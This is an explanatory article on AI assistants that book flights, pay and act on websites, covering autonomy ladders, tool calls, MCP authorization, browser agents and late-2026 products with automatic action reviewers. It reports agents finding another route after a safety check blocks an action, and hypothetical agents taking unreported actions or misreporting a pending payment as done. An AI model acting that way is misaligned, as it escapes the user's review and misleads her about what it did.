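# AI assistants that act on websites and online services without human review

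## What separates an assistant that acts from one that suggests?

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to carry out a user's requests. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The best-known assistant, OpenAI's ChatGPT, could only answer with text when it appeared in late 2022. Someone who asked it about a trip got a few paragraphs and then went to an airline's website to buy the ticket. Companies have since connected assistants to airline websites, shops, inboxes, calendars and payment services, so an assistant can now buy the ticket as well as recommend it.

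Assistants have acted on online services in two ways, through APIs and through ordinary web pages. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands through which one program uses another company's service. An airline's API might include one command that returns the flights on a given date and another that reserves a seat. To use it, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a function and its inputs, and other software executes the call. Using the ordinary web page needs no cooperation from the airline. A browser agent reads the page, clicks and types, much as a customer would.

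An agent is an assistant that takes a series of actions on its own and reads the result of each before choosing the next. "On its own" means only that no person steps in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely deployed systems, likewise uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

An assistant that acts differs from one that suggests in the software that handles the model's output, and in whether a person can check that output before the software runs. "The only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text," OpenAI wrote in March 2023, when it announced the first connections between ChatGPT and other companies' services. Other software has to carry out any instructions in that text. As the programmer Simon Willison (2023) told developers a few months later, "Your code executes the function." The two kinds of assistant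 may therefore run on the same model and produce nearly the same words. If the model writes "the 9:15 nonstop," a traveller might read it as advice, or a booking system might use it to buy the ticket.

### From advice to an action nobody reports

Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Los Angeles on Friday". At the lowest level of autonomy, the assistant lists flights for the user to compare and book. At the second level, it prepares a draft, such as a filled-in booking form, which the user checks and submits. At the third, it submits the form itself, but only after the user allows that one action through an approval prompt. At the fourth, it buys the ticket and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it takes actions that it never reports. While buying the ticket, it may have declined the insurance, accepted the airline's tracking cookies and left a box for marketing emails ticked,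 without mentioning any of this in its summary.

The approval prompt is a form of step review, in which a person looks at a proposed action before it takes effect and can stop or change it. On the two lower rungs, the traveller reviews each action without noticing, because she has to carry it out by hand. The two upper rungs have no step review. A report lets her cancel if the fare allows it, but only after the assistant has paid the airline.

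In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for people who operated undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) returned to it. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

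Parasuraman and colleagues also divided any task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different degree. An assistant that only suggests a flight may already search, compare and choose, leaving the traveller to carry out the choice. To do that, she has to open the fare page, type her name and see the total, so she looks at the choice a second time whether she meant to or not. If the assistant also makes the purchase, that second look is lost. They make the general point in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

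*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale with five levels, each defined by the user's role. An operator (level 1) plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action. An observer (level 5) can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort their agents by risk, has adopted these levels.

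The three ladders line up only roughly:

| Rung | Level in Parasuraman and colleagues | User's role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Draft that the user carries out | 4 | Operator or collaborator |
| Action that the user approves | 5 | Approver, or any lower role |
| Action reported afterwards | 7, or 8 if the user has to ask | Observer, or approver for steps that need no sign-off |
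| Action never reported | 9 and 10 | None |

The last cell is empty because Feng and colleagues give even the observer a log. They also grade whole products, but a single booking can involve several levels. An assistant may accept tracking without telling the user, then stop for approval at the payment page two pages later. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Such agents can still take many steps that no one sees.

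Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". A developer can therefore make even a very capable agent ask before every step. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Giving it a browser and a saved credit card increases its agency and the damage it could do, but doesn't change its autonomy.

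Their proposed test fits this definition less well. An evaluator would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then with approvals, then with consultation, and so on until it passed some threshold of success. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. A browser agent that runs unattended and buys the wrong ticket would fail the first round and be rated less autonomous, even though nobody reviewed its actions. The agent's design is a better guide to who checks its actions.

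In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) raises a more basic objection to all such ladders. He argues that one-dimensional scales wrongly assume that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and points to elevators and cameras, which are highly automated but which people still feel they operate. He also quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The objection applies to assistants as well. A traveller who has told her assistant "nonstop, under $300, refundable, no new accounts" keeps a good deal of control over a purchase she never reviews, while one who clicks "allow" on a fare she has not read keeps very little. The ladder shows when a person has the chance to review an action, but her control over the outcome depends on what she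 told the assistant beforehand.

### How assistants came to act, 2021 to mid-2025

The early research systems could read but not change anything. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser that could search, follow links, scroll and quote. They judged the risk of real-world side effects very low because the model could not fill in forms. They noted that a model with that ability could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide which APIs to call, when, and with what inputs. All five of its tools, including a calculator and a calendar, only returned information.

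Commercial products went further in 2023. In March, OpenAI began a limited release of plugins that linked ChatGPT to Expedia, KAYAK, OpenTable, Instacart and others, though its own browsing plugin could not submit forms. In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models that could turn a request to email a friend into a structured function call, and advised developers to have users confirm any email, post or purchase. Other companies automated web pages instead. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) names MultiOn and Skyvern as early tools that could streamline buying a plane ticket.

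In October 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta in which the Claude model looked at a screen, moved a cursor, clicked and typed. The company called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Using only screenshots, it completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent for consumers, followed in January 2025. Feng and colleagues placed it at level 2, with the user as collaborator. In 2025 Arunasalam and colleagues still wrote that users typically had to carry out an assistant's suggestions by hand. That description no longer fits the products of 2026, which a later section covers.

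### What the flight request leaves open

"Book me a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" fixes a city and a day. Even the city is loose, since greater Los Angeles has several airports. Before anyone can pay, someone or something has to settle at least the following:

- the price: the lowest fare on offer, or a bit more for a humane departure time, and whether there is a ceiling
- the number of stops, where a connection may save money and cost half a day
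- emissions, which differ between flights on the same route, and whether a cleaner flight is worth a higher fare
- the airline, including any the traveller avoids or collects miles with
- the fare conditions, meaning refunds, changes, bags and the choice of seat
- the data shared along the way: tracking cookies, a new account, a phone number, a stored card

There are also the departure airport and time, the return flight if she wants one, and the website to search. A human travel agent would ask about some of these and know the rest from last time.

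An assistant's default choice is whatever it picks when the instruction leaves the matter open. The term applies whether the software weighed several options or took the first result on the page, and the traveller can't tell which it did.

A preference is a concrete wish about the options at hand, such as a nonstop flight or a vegan meal, while a value is more general. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, describe values as relatively stable principles about what is desirable or appropriate, and preferences as the choices and trade-offs people make in a given context while pursuing them. A value doesn't determine a preference by itself, because the same value can call for different actions in different settings. For a traveller who values sustainability, it might mean the flight with the lowest emissions, a nonstop at any price,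 or a train.

Arunasalam and colleagues define an implicit value as a principle that guides a choice even though the task description did not state it. They had people in mind first, such as someone who shows environmentalism by paying extra for a cleaner flight without being asked. Applied to a language model, the term describes a pattern in its choices, whether or not the model cares about anything. One of the 30 everyday tasks in their study was a choice between flights with different carbon emissions, and a later section gives the measured defaults.

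Arunasalam and colleagues also distinguish between explicit decisions, where the user supplies a list and the assistant selects from it, and implicit ones, such as recommending three recipes out of all possible dishes. Booking a flight involves both. Choosing among twelve search results is explicit enough, and a careful user could check the choice against the same results. But the assistant has already decided to search one travel site and skip the others, and the results don't show the flights that decision excluded.

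Gebreegziabher and colleagues name three sources for the default: preferences embedded in the model's training text, the reward functions that scored its behaviour in training, and a guess at the user's intent based on earlier interactions. Only the guess uses information about this traveller, and a new customer has no earlier interactions to base it on.

How many of these choices reach her depends on the assistant's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a report. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what she wants from the report. If she is an approver, it has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks her to confirm it. For the flight, the assistant might ask a consultant "Do you mind a stop if it saves $90?" and an approver "Buy this ticket?" By the time it asks the second question, it has chosen the airline, the connection and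 the fare conditions, and she may not learn from the question that there was a nonstop flight.

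## How does a model's output become an action on another company's system?

An ordinary program inside the assistant turns the model's text into actions, and it works in a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model returns either an action or an answer for the user. If it returns an action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer. Booking a flight might take seven rounds through an API and fifty on a website.

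### Calling a service through its API

Before the first round, the program gives the model a description of each tool. The description contains a name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and a list of its inputs, with the type of each and whether the call needs it. The model doesn't see the airline's code or its database. For a traveller in Chicago who wants to fly to Los Angeles on Friday, the model's tool call might look like this:

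```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "arguments": {
    "from": "ORD",
    "to": "LAX",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "sort_by": "price",
    "max_results": 5
  }
}
```

Nothing happens outside the assistant until the program checks that the call is well formed and sends it to the travel service. The service runs the search and returns a list of flights. The program adds the list to the model's text, and the next round begins.

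If the service can't carry out a call, it returns an error message, which the model can often use to correct the call. For example, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), part of a standard explained below, includes the message "Invalid departure date: must be in the future". The model can then try again with a new date. But a service catches only the mistakes that break its rules. If the model had picked the wrong Friday, the search would have run without an error. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that models can misapply a tool's input format, or fail when a tool returns something unexpected.

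### A shared format for tools

A developer can write a separate connection for every service, but that is a lot of work. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP sets the format of the messages they exchange. A company that wants assistants to use its service runs an MCP server. An assistant requests a list of the server's tools, receives their descriptions and calls them much as in the example above. With permission, any assistant that follows the protocol can use the tools on any MCP server.

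When the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Developers download the same kits repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of the number of users. Managers at Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services endorsed the release, which is better evidence that competing companies have settled on one format.

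Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the user naming one. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a call's inputs before sending it and log tool use. It marks these recommendations "SHOULD" and its requirements "MUST", so a developer can build an assistant that makes every call without asking the user and still follow the protocol.

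The protocol does not store information between calls. In one of the specification's examples, a shop's server creates a basket and returns the identifier "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model has to repeat each time it adds an item. If the model loses track of the identifier during a long task, the server cannot connect the next item to that basket.

The July version also gives servers a simpler way to pause a call and request a confirmation or a missing detail from the user. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, wants to use it to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The company behind the service can decide when to ask. An airline, for example, could require confirmation before selling a non-refundable fare, even if the assistant's developer never thought about refunds.

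To resume, the assistant sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. TinyFish's vendor newsletter *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP itself does not ensure a repeated call takes effect only once. Unless the airline guards against repeats, it could charge twice for the same ticket.

### Permission to act as the user

Anyone can search for flights, but the assistant needs the traveller's permission to book on her account. She could give it her password, but then it could do everything she can. OAuth, an older standard that MCP builds on, lets her grant narrower permission without sharing her password.

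The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) sets out how an assistant gets permission to use another company's server. If the assistant sends a request to an airline's server without permission, the server refuses it and usually names the scope (the type of access) that the request needs. The assistant then opens the airline's authorization page in a browser, where the traveller signs in and approves the access. The airline issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to every later request. The token works only on the server it was issued for and within its scope. For example, a token for reading files doesn't allow the assistant to change them. If the assistant tries, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the assistant can ask the user for wider access.

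Access tokens expire, but the airline may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token without asking the traveller again. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become particularly important, because agents may "continue operating long after the initial user interaction". For example, a traveller might approve access in March, and the assistant might make a booking in December without involving them.

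A scope usually describes a kind of action, so permission to make bookings would cover a $199 seat with a connection as well as a $900 seat in first class. But the specification lets a server set the required scope according to the details of each request, so an airline could require fresh permission for any fare above, say, $500.

### Operating the web page

If a company offers no public API for a task, a browser agent can still use the company's website. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the popular research and commercial agents it examined follow the same general cycle of observing the page, planning the next action, acting, and starting again.

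The agent may give the model the page's code (HTML), often cut down to the parts that matter for the next decision. It may also use a screenshot, sometimes with added marks, or the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids. Many agents combine these formats because each can leave something out. The tree may lack a price that the site displays as an image, and a screenshot usually covers only the visible part of the page.

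Adding images doesn't always help. Most of the agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks with vision turned on. Those agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

The model's reply names one of a small set of actions: click something, type text, scroll, or go to another page. Automation software such as Playwright or Selenium then performs the action in the browser. Each browser action is also a tool call. An airline's API might offer a "book_flight" tool, whereas a browser offers "click", whose effect depends on the page. An agent can use both kinds of tool in one task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, sends clicks and typing through an MCP server and runs text commands on the same machine.

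The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that it has reached the user's goal. In this basic design nobody else checks the result, so an agent that mistakes a "payment pending" page for a confirmation will report that it bought a ticket when it hasn't. The model also receives the page's text in the same input as the user's request, and may mistake some of that text for an instruction. A later section covers this problem, called prompt injection.

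If the traveller is already signed in to the airline's site, an agent working in her browser is signed in too. After she enters her password, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in her browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every request, so the site treats the agent's clicks as hers. The agent can look through her past trips, spend her miles, pay with her stored card and change her contact details. No scope limits it to booking flights, or to flights under $300. One of the few remaining limits is that some sites ask for the password again or send a code to her phone before a payment.

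Many websites try to keep automated visitors out altogether. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested their agents on copies of real sites partly to avoid such defences. In November 2026 the internet company Cloudflare launched Kitesurf, a browser built only for AI agents. Kitesurf can't keep long-term logins or get past certain bot checks, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own* (2026).

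### How the two routes compare

An agent using a browser can try to use almost any site that a person can, including one it has never encountered, while an API covers only what the company has chosen to offer. For example, an airline's API might let an agent search for flights but not request refunds.

Where an API exists, it should be more reliable than a website, because its inputs have fixed names and the service checks them. On a website, the agent may have to deal with a pop-up, a redesigned menu or a button that moves as the page loads. APIs can also cause problems, including through changes that a traveller using the airline's website would hardly notice, such as renamed inputs or data returned in a different order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing agents with both of these changes and with tools that time out.

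The API also leaves a better record. Each call has a name, inputs and a result, so the log shows that the assistant asked for five flights sorted by price. A browser agent's log may show only a click at some position on the screen. To find out what agents had done on their test sites, Ersoy and colleagues added code to every page to record clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and filmed the sessions. Few shops monitor agents this closely. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify both AI traffic and the purchases that result from it.

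### The flight request from start to finish

Suppose the assistant has access to a travel service and sends the search call shown earlier. The service returns the five cheapest itineraries, priced from $199 to $262, and all of them have a stop. The cheapest nonstop costs $289 and would have been sixth on the list. The rest of the run might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What this settles |
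|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks the travel service to search | Which airlines and fares can appear |
| 2 | Sends the search call | Airports, date, sort order, length of the list |
| 3 | Selects the $199 itinerary | Price ahead of travel time and emissions |
| 4 | Chooses the basic fare | Refunds, changes, bags, seat |
| 5 | Creates the booking with her saved details | Which email address and phone number the airline gets |
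| 6 | Pays with the stored card | The purchase |
| 7 | Writes a report | What she learns about steps 1 to 6 |

A developer could put an approval prompt before any of these steps. The obvious place is before step 6, because that is when the payment happens. By then the agent has already chosen the search terms, the sort order and the shortlist, and the prompt won't show the $289 nonstop. The next section covers where actual products stop for approval.

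Asking the assistant whether there was anything better might not help her. The model received only five flights, and the nonstop wasn't one of them, so it could compare only those five unless it searched again. A prompt before step 2 would show her the inputs in time to change them. But she would have to realise that "max_results: 5" together with "sort_by: price" could hide every nonstop flight, and most people would probably click "allow".

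On the airline's website, the same purchase requires many smaller actions. The agent has to respond to the cookie banner, type the city, pick an airport from a menu, scroll past a seat map and find the link that declines insurance. The airline also makes some of the choices through the site's default settings. For example, it chooses the sort order if the results page lists "recommended" flights first and the agent doesn't change that.

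### How errors add up

The number of steps matters because a single mistake can spoil the whole task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% a step, the seven steps in the table all succeed about 93% of the time, and a 50-step website run succeeds about 60% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting all 50 steps right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

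This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent notices its mistakes and fixes them. If it catches half of them in time, the effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a step, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to about 78%. How much this helps depends on where the mistake occurs. The agent can retype a wrong date on the search form, but after step 6 it needs the airline's cooperation to change it.

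*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, and a new message changes the task halfway through. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. An agent that got each call right 99% of the time would complete 318 calls without error about 4% of the time.

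The best agent in the June 2026 results, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it took a similar number of steps, its success rate would be about 99.5% per step, counting repaired mistakes as successes. It rarely had trouble using the mouse or keyboard. Agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, skipped the final check, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

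The same agent scored 54.8% when the benchmark gave partial credit. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but it matters less to someone booking a flight, because an agent can complete most of the steps correctly and still pay for a ticket for the wrong day.

### What agents could do in late 2026

On short tasks, agents now succeed most of the time. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the current version of OSWorld, listed the top agent at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without access to the accessibility tree. In 2024, Claude scored 14.9% on the original test. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, so they are fairly similar to booking a flight.

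Scores on longer tasks have also risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. These scores give partial credit and cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so they aren't directly comparable with the 54.8% from June, and are even less comparable with the 20.6%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, but that was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%.

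OpenAI also reports progress on guessing, saying that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer "could change the outcome". In the flight example, whether the model asks about a stop in Denver depends on whether it treats the stop as a routine gap.

Most of these scores are averages over tasks, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. An agent that scores 80% might always complete the same four tasks out of five, or it might complete each of the five 80% of the time. The first agent is much easier to use unattended because its owner can learn which task to do herself.

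Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed or fail by running each task several times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this with other measures, including how well agents perform with faulty tools and reworded requests, and applied them to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability.

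Newer models show a similar gap even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. When it tried each variant four times, it got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of the groups. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

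Failures cluster on particular questions. If each try were independent, a 93.4% success rate on one try would give only about a 34% chance of being right on all 16, but the actual figure is much higher. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. Repeating a step can help an agent with the second kind of failure, but it will probably repeat the first.

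Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction or a wrong count. This matters for agents that work from screenshots, which have to tell which price belongs to which flight and which box is ticked. More reasoning did little to help on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions.

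Every question was one that at least one model had already got wrong, so an agent will probably misread an ordinary booking page less often than these figures suggest. The models also answered each question in one turn, without tools. An agent on a website takes many turns, which let it look at the page again but give it many more chances to go wrong.

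## Which steps do current assistants take without asking?

The assistants on sale in December 2026 search, read and browse without asking, and most still stop before spending the user's money. For actions between these, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the company behind the Grok models) each introduced an automatic check this year, in which a second AI system decides whether a proposed action can run. With the check on, most actions go ahead without an approval prompt. When the check blocks an action, the agent sometimes finds another way to do the job without asking the user.

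### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026), so it can keep working after the user closes her laptop. It also has a browser, and plugins connect it to "over 4,000 apps", according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). When a dot signs in this way, no OAuth scope limits it to one kind of action on the account.

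A dot starts some work without being asked. When the user isn't working with it, it reads her connected apps and looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research its tools are read-only, so it can open a message but can't send or delete one. In an OpenAI example that Reynar quotes, a dot found that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

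Ortiz, who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot and gave it no other input. It began notifying her of things it had noticed, which amazed her. She hadn't told it which of her affairs deserved attention, so it chose by default, though she could easily ignore its choice.

Users can set rules for actions that change something. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users as defining what their dots can do on their own. It also describes Custom Rules for users' preferences and a separate check before a dot acts. A new activity view shows background work and lets the user stop or redirect it. The dot doesn't wait for the user to look, so this falls short of reviewing each step.

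OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans, then added them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. It will turn them on by default for enterprise customers after a free trial that runs to 13 January.

Companies can already have ChatGPT do recurring work with nobody present. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* introduce "team tasks", which run on a schedule or when an event triggers them. A team might use one to post a weekly project update to a Slack channel. The account that the company has connected determines what the task can see and do, and colleagues don't each have to connect their own. Administrators manage which actions an app can take and which need approval, so the person whose project appears in the weekly update may have had no say in whether someone checks it first.

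### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

In May 2026, OpenAI let people link their bank accounts to ChatGPT and ask about their budgets and unusual spending. The company said ChatGPT would not be able to make transactions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT Wallet, which followed on 13 November, lets a dot pay for things. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, describes the steps:

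1. The user adds a bank card once.
2. Her dot helps to find the item and prepare the purchase.
3. She reviews the items and the total, and picks the card to use.
4. She approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
5. Wallet charges the card with a payment token, a stand-in for the card's number, expiry date and security code, and produces a record of the purchase.

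Wallet launched for US Pro subscribers and reached US Plus subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The agent receives a token instead of the card number, so it can't leak the number. The fingerprint check shows that the phone's owner approved the purchase, though she may have done so without reading the fare conditions.

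OpenAI said in its announcement that users would eventually be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters". These parameters would be spending limits, categories of purchase and time periods. On the ladder from the first section, this would move purchases from actions the user approves to actions the user hears about afterwards. A traveller could approve "flights, up to $300, this month", and the assistant could then book a flight without showing them the fare first.

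When OpenAI launched its first checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Fortune's reporter could already easily imagine users one day authorising the whole purchase with a single request. With Wallet, the dot now does most of the preparation, and the user reviews the purchase near the end.

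### Claude and the coding agents

The largest change to approval prompts came first in coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands on a computer. These agents take so many small actions that a prompt for each one soon becomes a nuisance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to offer two modes. The default mode let it work freely inside a sandbox, which limits what its commands can touch, and required the user's permission for anything outside. The other mode, "Full Access", removed both the limits and the prompts.

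*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third mode that OpenAI added in April 2026. The sandbox stays, but a separate agent now reviews the actions that would cross its boundary.

Anthropic went further by making its version, "auto mode", the default. New sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, started in auto mode from 14 August for individual subscribers and small teams. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route.

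In Claude Code, the check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. The user can't simply approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination; she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers rely on). The company reports that its check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, a result that a later section examines.

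These categories come from programming and only partly fit a flight booking. Buying a non-refundable ticket is hard to reverse and happens on another company's system, but the traveller did ask for a ticket.

### xAI's Grok Bot

Grok Bot does more on its own with payments than a dot does. Its documentation, xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, gives unusually exact rules for when it stops. The Bot works on a cloud computer with a browser, uses the apps the user connects, and signs in with passwords stored in a feature called Vault. It can also run commands on the user's own Mac or Windows computer, but by default it asks every time. A user can have several Bots, which all share the same cloud computer and its signed-in browser sessions. If she signs one Bot in to her airline account there, the others can use that account too.

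An automatic check called Auto Review is on by default, and most actions run without asking the user. When the user requests an email from the Bot's own address in chat, it goes out as soon as Auto Review allows it. If a scheduled routine or an incoming message led the Bot to write the email, it stays a draft until the user presses Send. Forwarded messages from that address, and emails with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read, always wait for the user's approval.

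Grok Bot can pay without asking if the user has saved a bank card in Vault. The card "fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time", and xAI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save one. Auto Review may still stop a particular purchase. In chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can also see the card's number and security code so that it can type them, which a dot using ChatGPT Wallet can't do.

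The approval prompt offers "Allow once" and "Always allow". If the user picks "Always allow", the Bot saves a rule, and similar actions can then run without approval. Users can write up to 20 such rules, and up to 20 others that make the Bot ask first. If the two kinds conflict, the Bot asks. Users can also turn off Auto Review, unless their employer requires it, and the Bot will then run actions without checking them first.

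xAI advises users to keep sending, publishing, purchasing, deletion and changes to production systems behind approval. Its own default settings don't do this for a requested email or a purchase with a saved card. Someone who wants the recommended arrangement has to write the rules herself, and the people who most need them are probably the least likely to read the documentation.

Products also differ in what they do when the user doesn't answer. When Grok Bot is working on a chat request, its prompt waits indefinitely. During background work, the prompt expires after 30 minutes and the Bot doesn't take the action. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent needed the user's input to check out a shopping basket, but in some cases it could continue after asking for feedback and getting none, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent and directs people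 to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks, according to its *ChatGPT agent* help page.

### Purchases on preset conditions, and separate wallets

Google has designed shopping features that use conditions the shopper sets in advance. In May 2025 it announced that people would be able to choose a product and the price they would pay, and be notified when the price fell. Google's software would complete the checkout on the shop's website only after the shopper confirmed the details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, also supports purchases while the user is away. The user first signs a mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy when it finds something within those limits.

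A price limit such as "under $300" lets the user control how much she spends but not any details she left out. Both a $199 flight with a stop and a $289 nonstop would meet it.

Meta's assistant, Muse, shops on other companies' websites, though Amazon moved to block it almost immediately, as Steele notes. Other firms sell a wallet separately from the assistant. In July 2026, the payments company MoonPay unveiled PayBox, a wallet for non-technical users of Claude and ChatGPT (Roberts, 2026, *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*). A separate wallet can have its own approval settings, so the assistant's settings may no longer be the only ones that matter.

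The products with the clearest published rules compare as follows:

| Product | What it can reach | What it does unasked | Where it stops for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots | Own cloud computer and browser, over 4,000 apps, saved logins | Reads connected apps and looks for ways to help | Depends on her Custom Rules and a separate check; every Wallet purchase |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Bank cards she has added | Nothing | Review of items and total, then a security check |
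| Codex with Auto-review | Files and commands in a sandbox, and more if the reviewer agrees | Most coding steps | When it can't find a safer way after a refusal |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Files, commands and connected tools | Actions that the check judges safe | When it asks after a block, or after repeated blocks |
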